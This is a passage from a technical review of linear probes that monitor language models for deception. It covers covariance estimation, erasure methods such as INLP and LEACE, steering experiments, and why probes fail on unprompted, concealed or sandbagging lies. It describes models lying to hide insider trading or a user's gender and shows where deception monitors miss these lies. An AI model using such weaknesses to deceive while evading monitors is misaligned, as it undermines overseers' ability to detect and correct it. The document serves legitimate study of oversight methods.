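| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Bhandari and colleagues then gradually removed the correlations from LDA's covariance matrix while keeping each feature's variance. LDA's AUROC fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65, so much of what a linear probe can detect here depends on the correlations. The ranking of probes may not carry over to new data, though, since the difference of means was the best probe for Qwen on one of the other question sets.

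A small neural network outperformed LDA on the trivia questions in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81. Part of its advantage could come from computing something that the language model hadn't. Whether "True" is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer's correctness, and a non-linear probe can compute that combination itself. Bhandari and colleagues raise this possibility but don't resolve it.

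### The price of measuring covariance

For an activation of 3,072 numbers, Σ has about 4.7 million distinct entries to estimate. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a round cloud whose variance is 1 in every direction. Even with 20,000 examples, the measured variances along the cloud's axes would range from 0.37 to 1.94. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

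For Gaussian classes, we can work out how much performance this costs. Let D be the best possible d′, d the number of dimensions, and n the number of labelled answers, half from each class. If n is well above d and both are large, an LDA probe scores approximately

d′² = (1 − d/n) × D⁴ / (D² + 4d/n)

on new data. The factor 1 − d/n comes from errors in the covariance. The other factor comes from errors in the mean difference. In a space where the clouds are round, each class's average has an error variance of 2/n in every direction, so their difference has 4/n, which adds up to 4d/n over all d directions. For an activation of 4,000 numbers and a best possible d′ of 2, this gives:

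| Labelled answers | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ on new answers | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.92 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Bhandari and colleagues' results roughly fit the formula. When they increased the training set from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million, LDA's AUROC on test questions rose from 0.56 to 0.61 for Llama and from 0.60 to 0.63 for Qwen. If we treat the results from the larger set as the best possible, the formula predicts 0.55 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen with the smaller set. Most of the predicted loss comes from errors in estimating the mean difference, because the signal is weak and small errors in many directions can outweigh it.

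With fewer answers than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so plain LDA is impossible. Sadeghi and Becker show that if one adds λ to the variances and then lets it shrink to zero, the probe ends up using only the part of Δμ that lies along directions in which the training answers within each class don't vary. This probe separates the training answers perfectly, but new answers will probably vary along those directions.

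Near-copies of a feature make a probe's weights unstable even when the probe works well. Suppose two features both shift by 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. The best weights are then 0.51 and 0.51. If sampling error changes the estimated shifts to 1.05 and 0.95, LDA gives weights of 1.51 and −0.49. The second weight has the wrong sign, but the probe's d′ falls only from 1.01 to 0.97. A weight may therefore change sign between two training runs of the probe because of sampling error alone, without any difference in the model.

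Shrinkage reduces this instability by mixing the measured covariance matrix with a simpler one. The version that Bhandari and colleagues used multiplies every correlation by 1 − α and leaves the variances unchanged. With α = 0.1, the weights on the near-copies become 0.88 and 0.19, and d′ returns to 1.01. When a probe needs the correlation to cancel noise, shrinkage lowers d′, but only slightly if α is small. In the example with length, an α of 0.1 lowers d′ from 1.67 to 1.65, and an α of 0.5 lowers it to 1.39.

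The right amount of shrinkage depends on the sample size. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates α from the data, and it gave values below 0.0001 on Bhandari and colleagues' full training sets. Even the α that worked best on validation questions changed the test AUROC by at most 0.01. But with a deception dataset of a few hundred answers, the choice between the difference of means, strong shrinkage and a strong L2 penalty could matter more than anything else about the probe.

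### Training with a handful of lies

A developer who monitors a deployed model may have thousands of ordinary answers and only a few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the ordinary answers help train a probe. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and dishonesty from those of Llama-3.3-70B. The dishonesty examples came from MASK, a benchmark that first elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. They kept only questions on which the model's belief was correct.

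They compared balanced training sets with sets that contained the same positives and many more negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They gave the rare class more weight to make up for its small size. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives, in points of AUROC or percentage points of hit rate, for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in hit rate at 1% false alarms |
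|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |

We would expect a gain because more negatives reduce the error in the negative class's average. With five positives and five negatives, the mean difference has an error variance of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 times a feature's own variance. With 340 negatives, this falls to 0.203. More negatives can't bring it below 0.2, because the positive class's average still comes from only five examples. More negatives would also improve an estimate of Σ if lies and ordinary answers vary in the same ways. But Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test LDA or the plain difference of means, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from covariance.

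They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam messages modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With ten or twenty times as many, performance fell, probably because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

Some of their probes were logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, trained on a sparse autoencoder's latents. Before training, they kept only the 1,024 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. Selecting latents one at a time ignores covariance, even if the probe trained on them doesn't. It would discard the length feature from the earlier example, whose average doesn't differ between the classes, and lose the gain in d′ from 1 to 1.67.

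The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gains are averages over the strongest probes, and spam is an easy concept for a language model. When the researchers tested the email-trained probes on text messages, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the hit rate by 3.1 points.

### Predicting activations from labels

All of these methods predict a label from the activations, so they can rely on a correlated property, such as secrecy, instead of the one a researcher cares about. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from several labelled properties at once.

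Suppose 80% of the false answers in a dataset are secrets, compared with 20% of the true ones. Falsehood raises feature F by 1, secrecy raises feature S by 1, and neither affects the other's feature. The mean difference between false and true answers is then 1 for F and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for S, so secrecy looks like part of falsehood. An encoding probe fits

h = a₀ + a₁ × (false) + a₂ × (secret) + remainder

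where a₁ and a₂ hold one number for each feature. Because the dataset includes open lies and secret truths, the fit can attribute the change in S entirely to secrecy. It finds a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1).

Shen and colleagues use the error of the fit instead of its coefficients. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the full set of properties leaves unexplained, then remove one group of properties, refit, and measure that share again. The increase is what the group contributes beyond the others. This avoids interpreting coefficients, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out is as hard in encoding models as in decoding models when the predictors are correlated.

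They applied the method to BERT, a text model, and to versions of the speech model wav2vec2. In the original wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing speaker identity from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance less than removing the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements, such as pitch. In a version trained to recognise speakers, identity accounted for nearly everything in the top layers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers with some success, although they contributed almost nothing to the activations' variance. A deception probe could likewise have a high AUROC while detecting a feature that accounts for a tiny part of the activations' variance.

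Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes that seem to detect grammar actually detect word identity, since many words nearly always have the same grammatical category. They removed the grammatical labels but kept a numerical description of each word. The unexplained variance rose in all three models they compared, so grammar explains some variance that the words don't. Words contributed more than grammar, but that comparison is less certain, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. When they compressed the word descriptions from 100 numbers to 25, the words' contribution to the speech model fell to about 57% of its original size.

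For deception, a researcher would label each answer for falsehood, secrecy, role-play, topic and length, then check how much worse the labels predict the activations when falsehood is left out. This controls only for the labeled properties. If every lie in the dataset is a secret and every true answer is open, removing either label alone changes nothing, because the other carries the same information. The method is also observational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. If leaving out falsehood increases the unexplained variance, the activations vary with falsehood after allowing for the other labels, but the model may not use that variation to produce its answer.

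## What it means that deception can be read from many directions

A researcher who has fitted a deception probe can delete its direction from the activations and train another probe on what remains. The second probe often works too, and sometimes even the twentieth does. A single feature that differs between lies and honest answers can produce many such directions, so twenty working probes don't show that the model represents deception in twenty separate places.

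### Counting directions by deleting them

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this procedure to strip gender from word representations. They called it iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the label, with weights w.
2. Subtract each activation's component along w, which gives h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The probe now gives every input the same score.
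3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label. The number of rounds is the count.

The accuracy in the last step has to be measured on examples outside the training set, since a probe can separate a small training set perfectly whatever its labels. The deletions guarantee that each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the right angles aren't evidence that the directions carry different information.

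A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased word vectors fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network could still tell them apart with 85% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to deception in four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model wrote short persuasive arguments for the right or wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and business ethics. Arguments for wrong answers counted as deceptive. Logistic regression probes on the last token's activation were at chance for the 1.5B models, reached 70–80% accuracy for the larger Qwen models, and exceeded 90% for DeepSeek 7B. INLP took about 20 rounds to bring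 the probes to chance in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

The labels are an imperfect proxy for intent. Models were prompted to persuade regardless of "factual accuracy", so a model that was mistaken about a fact could sincerely argue for a wrong answer. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

### One feature, two directions

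Take the earlier pair of features for falsehood and length, with Δμ = (1, 0), variances of 1 and a noise correlation of ρ = 0.8. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8) and is right 80% of the time. Deleting its direction leaves one direction, (0.8, 1). The falsehood feature still contributes to it, so the two classes still have different averages, and

d′² = ρ² / (1 + 3ρ²) = 0.22

A second probe is therefore right 59% of the time. INLP finds two directions, although only one feature differs between the classes. The second direction adds nothing to the first, whose score already has the full d′² of 2.78. Later directions also add nothing if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the first probe is the best one.

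The label can still be predicted after the best probe's direction is deleted because that direction differs from the mean difference, Δμ. Deleting it removes all of Δμ only if Δμ lies along one of the cloud's principal axes. Otherwise, with ideal probes and unlimited data, INLP needs one round for each distinct variance among the axes that Δμ has a component along. In the example these variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so INLP needs two rounds. An activation with thousands of numbers could have thousands of distinct variances, so a single feature could keep INLP going until the remaining signal was too weak to detect.

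INLP can also undercount features. Suppose two independent features each have a variance of 1, and each one's average differs by 1 between the two classes. The best probe adds the features, and deleting its direction makes the two classes' averages equal. INLP then stops after one round, even though two features distinguished the classes.

Sampling error also increases the number of directions from which deception can be read. For example, honest and deceptive answers might form two round clouds in 4,000 dimensions, with a best possible d′ of 2. If a difference-of-means probe is fitted to 8,000 answers, errors in the measured averages tilt it enough that deleting its direction leaves about a third of the squared distance between the true means. The best remaining probe would be right 72% of the time, compared with 84% for the best probe before the deletion.

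The gender experiment may be an example of overcounting. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the male-biased and female-biased words by their position along a single direction, from "she" to "he", so one direction defined the label. Removing the gender information still took dozens of rounds.

### Erasing a label with one edit

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With such a loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. If all classes have the same average activation, they have the same average score, so no set of weights can improve on a constant.

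With two classes, an edit along one direction is enough to make the averages equal. The edit that changes the activations least is

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ)) Δμ

where μ is the overall average and w is the best probe, scaled so that w·Δμ = 1. It uses the probe to measure the signal but subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, the edit replaces the falsehood feature with the value one would predict from length alone, and leaves length unchanged. Two rounds of INLP would delete both features.

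A linear probe can have an AUROC above chance even when honest and false answers have the same average, because AUROC depends on how the probe ranks examples, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose a probe scores every honest answer 0, 90% of the false ones 1, and the remaining false ones −9. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. This can't happen when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

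*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for removing gender from word vectors. Removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' other relationships less.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison for truthfulness. It used probes to detect whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were correct. It then separately applied INLP and RLACE, a method that searches for the single direction whose removal most impairs a linear probe. The table shows the AUROC before and after each method.

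| Model | Before | After removing one direction with RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Measured with INLP, correctness in Llama-3B occupies more than 32 directions, yet removing one well-chosen direction is enough to hide it. Cho and colleagues point out that one edit is always enough to hide a yes/no label, however many features carry it. The success of a single edit therefore doesn't mean that the model has only one representation of correctness.

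A third method was meant to determine the number of dimensions. It swaps a few dimensions between correct and incorrect answers and checks whether the prediction flips, and it worked best with one to five dimensions. But the predictions came from a classifier trained on saved activations, so the result shows how few dimensions a classifier needs and doesn't establish how many the language model uses.

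An INLP count therefore mainly measures how the mean difference lies relative to the noise. It also depends on the amount of data, the width of the activation and the stopping rule. The larger models that Boxo and colleagues tested have wider activations and started from higher accuracies, and either difference could raise the count even if the models have no additional representations of deception. Correlated features also raise the count, so INLP can't confirm that a probe detects deception and not those features, which is partly what Boxo and colleagues used it for.

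### Finding separate sources

Two separate sources of information should be able to vary independently. When the assistant answers "Sydney" to mislead a rival, one source might be the instruction to mislead and the other the stored fact that Australia's capital is Canberra. A researcher could keep the instruction but ask a question whose answer the model doesn't know, or keep the question and drop the instruction. If two directions depend on different sources, each change should mainly affect one direction.

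A separate source should also usually add information, so a probe using both directions should have a higher d′ on new answers. A higher d′ isn't conclusive, though, because the second direction may only be cancelling noise, as length does in the example. A more direct test would be to disable the part of the model that produces one signal and check whether the other still distinguishes lies from honest answers.

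### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model may carry information about deception that has no effect on its answers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information it carries. They used INLP to remove grammatical properties from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

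| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 94% | 7% | 12% |
| Fine parts of speech | 90% | 585 | 94% | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92% | 264 | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 94% | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

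Elazar and colleagues found that a probe on BERT could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. They suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property harmed performance.

For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did almost as much damage. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) says that an intervention should remove the target property completely and leave other properties alone. INLP often fails the second requirement because probes also put weight on other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes do this even in a setup designed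 to favour learning only the target concept.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeats the experiment for parts of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the property partly readable, while LEACE erased it by removing 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. Language models do appear to rely on parts of speech, since applying LEACE at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69.

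Deleting only one direction has the opposite problem, because redundancy can hide a causal role. The model may use a copy that the deletion leaves intact, as in the earlier case of a model with two copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) adds that the model may instead use only the deleted copy, in which case its behaviour collapses even though a new probe can still read the label from the other copy.

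Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On that task and a similar one, deleting the probe's direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting all the directions that INLP found removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%.

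In the tenth combination, one of the four trained networks still solved the task perfectly after a new probe had fallen to chance. That network may have used a non-linear representation of the state. In larger pretrained models, INLP usually removed its maximum of 256 directions before the probe fell to chance, so the measured damage probably understates the model's dependence. Jiang recommends refitting a probe after any deletion to check whether the information is gone.

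Other parts of the model can also compensate for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the output. This compensation is imperfect and noisy, according to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of it comes from components that already counteract others in the intact model, rather than from a response to damage. When a component's output is removed, that counteraction stops too. Either way, the change in the model's answer can understate what the deleted part contributed.

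### Interventions on truth and deception

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true. A probe for the statements' truth had an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's direction at one layer changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction affects behaviour.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the part of the direction responsible, deleting 16 latents at a time. Deleting the latents most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of the answers. Deleting latents that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated effect on the answer changed 12.1%, and deleting random latents changed 0.7%. The latents that most affect a probe's score can therefore have less effect on the model's answers than other latents do. Deleting the most closely aligned latents moved the probe's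 score about three times as much as deleting the second group, even though it changed fewer answers.

The deletions didn't make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any deletion. Deleting the 16 latents that ranked highly on both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so it mainly weakened the model's tendency to say "True". The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

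Steering gives stronger evidence that such directions can influence a model. When Cho and colleagues moved Qwen2-7B's activations from one end of their correctness direction to the other, its error rate fell from 61% to 52%, while random directions had almost no effect. The change ranged from 2.8 to 10 points across six models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark with latents related to deception suppressed, and 0.20 with them amplified.

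*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports the largest effects. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication. Adding a direction taken from instructed fabrication raised the average score from 6 to 85. When Luikham subtracted the direction, 97% of the previously fabricated answers became honest. Random directions did the same for 35%, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. There were also few fabricated answers to test.

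Luikham's best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. But a probe trained at that token could barely detect uninstructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the answer. This may be because the steering direction represents the instruction to deceive, which is enough to cause deception but is absent when the model deceives without being told to.

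Several smaller tests found no useful effect:

- *Rift* (2026) used a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations didn't produce coherent lies, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases.
- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer. Deleting the probe's direction restored none of the answers, while deleting a direction tied to the false answer restored 11.
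- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for refusing to answer could control the model's behaviour, but a direction for correctness could not.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because adding and deleting a direction test different things. Adding one shows that later layers can respond to it, though possibly through a route they don't use in ordinary answers. Deleting one tests whether the model depends on it, but other copies of the same information may hide that dependence. By Jiang's argument, neither the 18.1% in Gemma nor the null result in Minerva shows how much the model needs the information.

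A better test would apply LEACE at every layer, refit probes to confirm that they can no longer predict the label, and check whether the assistant still answers "Sydney". It would then compare the effect with that of erasing an unrelated label. The two classes of training answers would have to involve secrecy and instructions to mislead equally often, because LEACE erases every difference between the classes' averages, whatever its cause.

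## How deception probes fail when correlations change

Researchers usually train a deception probe on lies that are easy to produce, such as lies told on instruction, and hope that it will also detect lies that nobody asked for. These lies differ from the training examples in scenario, topic and wording. A probe that relies on a feature that merely correlated with lying in the training data can do well on every held-out answer from the same dataset and still fail in use.

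### A feature that stops tracking intent

Let y be the intent behind an answer, with y = 1 for deceptive and y = −1 for honest, each half of the time. Let s be the scenario, which is 1 if the prompt mentions a rival and −1 if it doesn't. The activation has one feature for each:

- a = y + noise with a standard deviation of 1
- b = s + noise with a standard deviation of 0.5

In the training data, s equals y for 95% of answers, because most of the lies were told to rivals. In later use, s equals y only half the time, so the scenario gives no information about intent.

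In training, the average of a differs by 2 between the classes, and the average of b differs by 1.8. Within a class, a has a variance of 1 and b has a variance of 0.44, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.19 comes from the few answers whose scenario doesn't match their intent. The two features are uncorrelated within each class, so LDA divides each feature's difference in averages by that feature's variance, which gives a weight of 2 for a and 4.1 for b. The probe relies about twice as heavily on the scenario as on intent because the scenario feature is less noisy.

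The LDA probe is right 95% of the time on new answers from the same source, but only 61% of the time once the scenario no longer predicts intent. A probe that uses only *a* is right 84% of the time in both cases. When scenario and intent disagree, the LDA probe is wrong 77% of the time, so it flags most honest answers to rivals and misses most lies to anyone else.

More answers from the same source wouldn't help, because these are already the weights that LDA would learn from unlimited data. What matters is how often the scenario matches the intent in training:

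| Scenario matches intent in training | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on b, relative to a | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy on similar answers | 84% | 87% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy once the scenario is uninformative | 84% | 81% | 69% | 61% | 54% |

Probes that score higher on held-out answers do worse later. A researcher who chose the training set with the highest test score would pick the one, out of five, whose probe later does worst.

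The probe fails because it relied on a signal correlation that happened to hold in training, where both a and b shifted with the label. The noise correlation between them is zero before and after the change. A change in noise correlation does less damage. The earlier probe that subtracts length from falsehood has an AUROC of 0.88 when the two features have a noise correlation of 0.8. If that correlation disappears, the AUROC falls to 0.71, a little below the 0.76 of the falsehood feature alone. It can't fall below 0.5, because falsehood still shifts with the label and length still doesn't. If a signal correlation reverses, the probe's whole ranking can reverse too, as it did in Jayabahu's game.

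The size of the drop also depends on the training method. The difference of means ignores the low variance of b and gives the features weights of 2 and 1.8. Its accuracy falls from 94% to 75%, a smaller drop than LDA's. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a 2024 forum post, reported the same pattern for probes that detect true statements, where LDA did better on the kind of data it was trained on and worse on other kinds. But if the scenario feature were noisier than the intent feature, LDA would rely on it less than the difference of means does, so this pattern isn't a general rule.

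### From instructed facts to strategic deception

Much of the work on deception probes starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to Natarajan and colleagues, each training example is a simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, entered as the model's own response. The fact appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement turned out to be true.

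The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites a reported hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across many harmless responses. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should come from those averages. With that correction, the hit rate on a test set called Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't reveal this kind of error. Zhang and colleagues' combined detector for falsified, concealed and evasive reports also had a high AUROC, 0.943, but caught only 35.9% of positives at a 2% false alarm rate per turn.

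A similar probe did worse on other datasets. Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma-2-9B's activations, using the same pair of instructions, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, and on one set drawn from the MASK benchmark it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on each set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest answers in those sets, although these probes may also have relied on shortcuts.

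Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for shortcuts in two of the original probes for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on the instructed facts and the other on Roleplaying, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues wrote responses that contain falsehoods but deceive nobody, such as sarcastic remarks, moves in a game of "Wrong Answers Only", and lines an actor rehearses. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of these. But they flagged less than 36% of paraphrases and translations of deceptive lines, so they weren't simply detecting false content.

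When the model completed facts according to what a medieval peasant would believe, the Roleplaying probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instructed-facts probe flagged 4%. The probes had apparently learned to rely on different things because their training sets differed. A researcher who tested them only on ordinary lies could have missed this difference.

Cooney and colleagues also trained models to hide something, for example to assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They fitted a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type to each model. The probes' median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies on the original models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Under the normal-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so part of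 the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The probe was also near chance when a prompt, instead of training, told the model to hide the user's gender, so the failure seems to come from this kind of lie and not only from the extra training.

### Components that transfer and components that don't

A probe that fails on new data may lack the information it needs, or it may be reading the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, set out to separate these explanations. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the Roleplaying answers, 172 deceptive and 59 honest, after dropping the ambiguous ones. They then tested them on three other datasets:

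- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden this, and somebody asks it to confirm that it used none.
- In Sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and not on others.

A logistic regression on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

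Yoo and Skapars next computed the principal components of the Roleplaying activations and kept the 100 with the most variance. When they trained probes on the test datasets using only these components, the AUROCs on held-out answers rose to 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. So the components contained the information the probes needed, but the Roleplaying probe had combined them in a way that didn't work on the test datasets.

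They then searched for components that carry over to the test datasets. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the test dataset, and stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying. The search selected an average of 8 components for Confirm, 14 for Sandbagging and 15 for Report, and the resulting probes came close to those trained on the test data. Because the search needs test labels to choose the components, it can't be used on new, unlabeled data, and its result is an upper bound on what better selection could achieve. Probes that used the components with the most variance did equally well on Confirm but much worse on Sandbagging and Report.

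The Roleplaying probe's weights did not identify the useful components. Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by weight, adjusted for how much each varies, and retrained the probe on the top few. Those components transferred no better than the full activations. Of the top 15, the search chose one for Report, one for Sandbagging and none for Confirm.

Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the test data was also unreliable, doing well on Report but falling below chance on Sandbagging. This ranking selects components that separate lies from honest answers in the test data, but the final weights come from Roleplaying, where the same component can point in the opposite direction. A component transfers only if its relation to the label has the same sign in both datasets, and preferably a similar strength, which can't be determined from either dataset's weights alone.

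Yoo and Skapars used GPT-5-mini to choose components without test labels. For each component, they gave the model the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No rating exceeded 6, so they kept the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs. The table compares the results on the two harder datasets.

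| How the probe was built | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the label-guided search on Report and 25% on Sandbagging. On Confirm, the starting point was already too high to tell the methods apart.

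The judge's descriptions give some idea of what transfers. The search chose one component for both Report and Sandbagging that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and the judge gave it a 6. The search also chose, for both datasets, a component that contrasts talk of illness and leave with talk of project status. The judge gave this one a 3, and it looks like a quirk of the role-play scenarios. Either the judge missed something general in it, or it helped for a reason unrelated to deception, such as cancelling noise.

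The evidence covers one model, one layer and one training dataset with only 59 honest answers. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the model, so the descriptions show what correlates with a component but not what the model uses it for. The improved probes are still weak monitors. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.881 catches about a quarter of the lies at a 1% false alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.662 catches about 4%.

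### Wording that gives harmful requests away

Shortcuts are easier to expose in classifiers for harmful requests than in classifiers for intent, because the labels are easier to check. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activation at a prompt's last token to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones. Across seven models, the classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

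One classifier for Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset and none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. It therefore scored some harmless prompts above every malicious one, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain its errors. Its malicious training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, which is mostly instructions. HarmBench's malicious prompts are also mostly instructions, so a classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would produce this result.

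To test the role of wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. Single words also had an effect, with the classifiers flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

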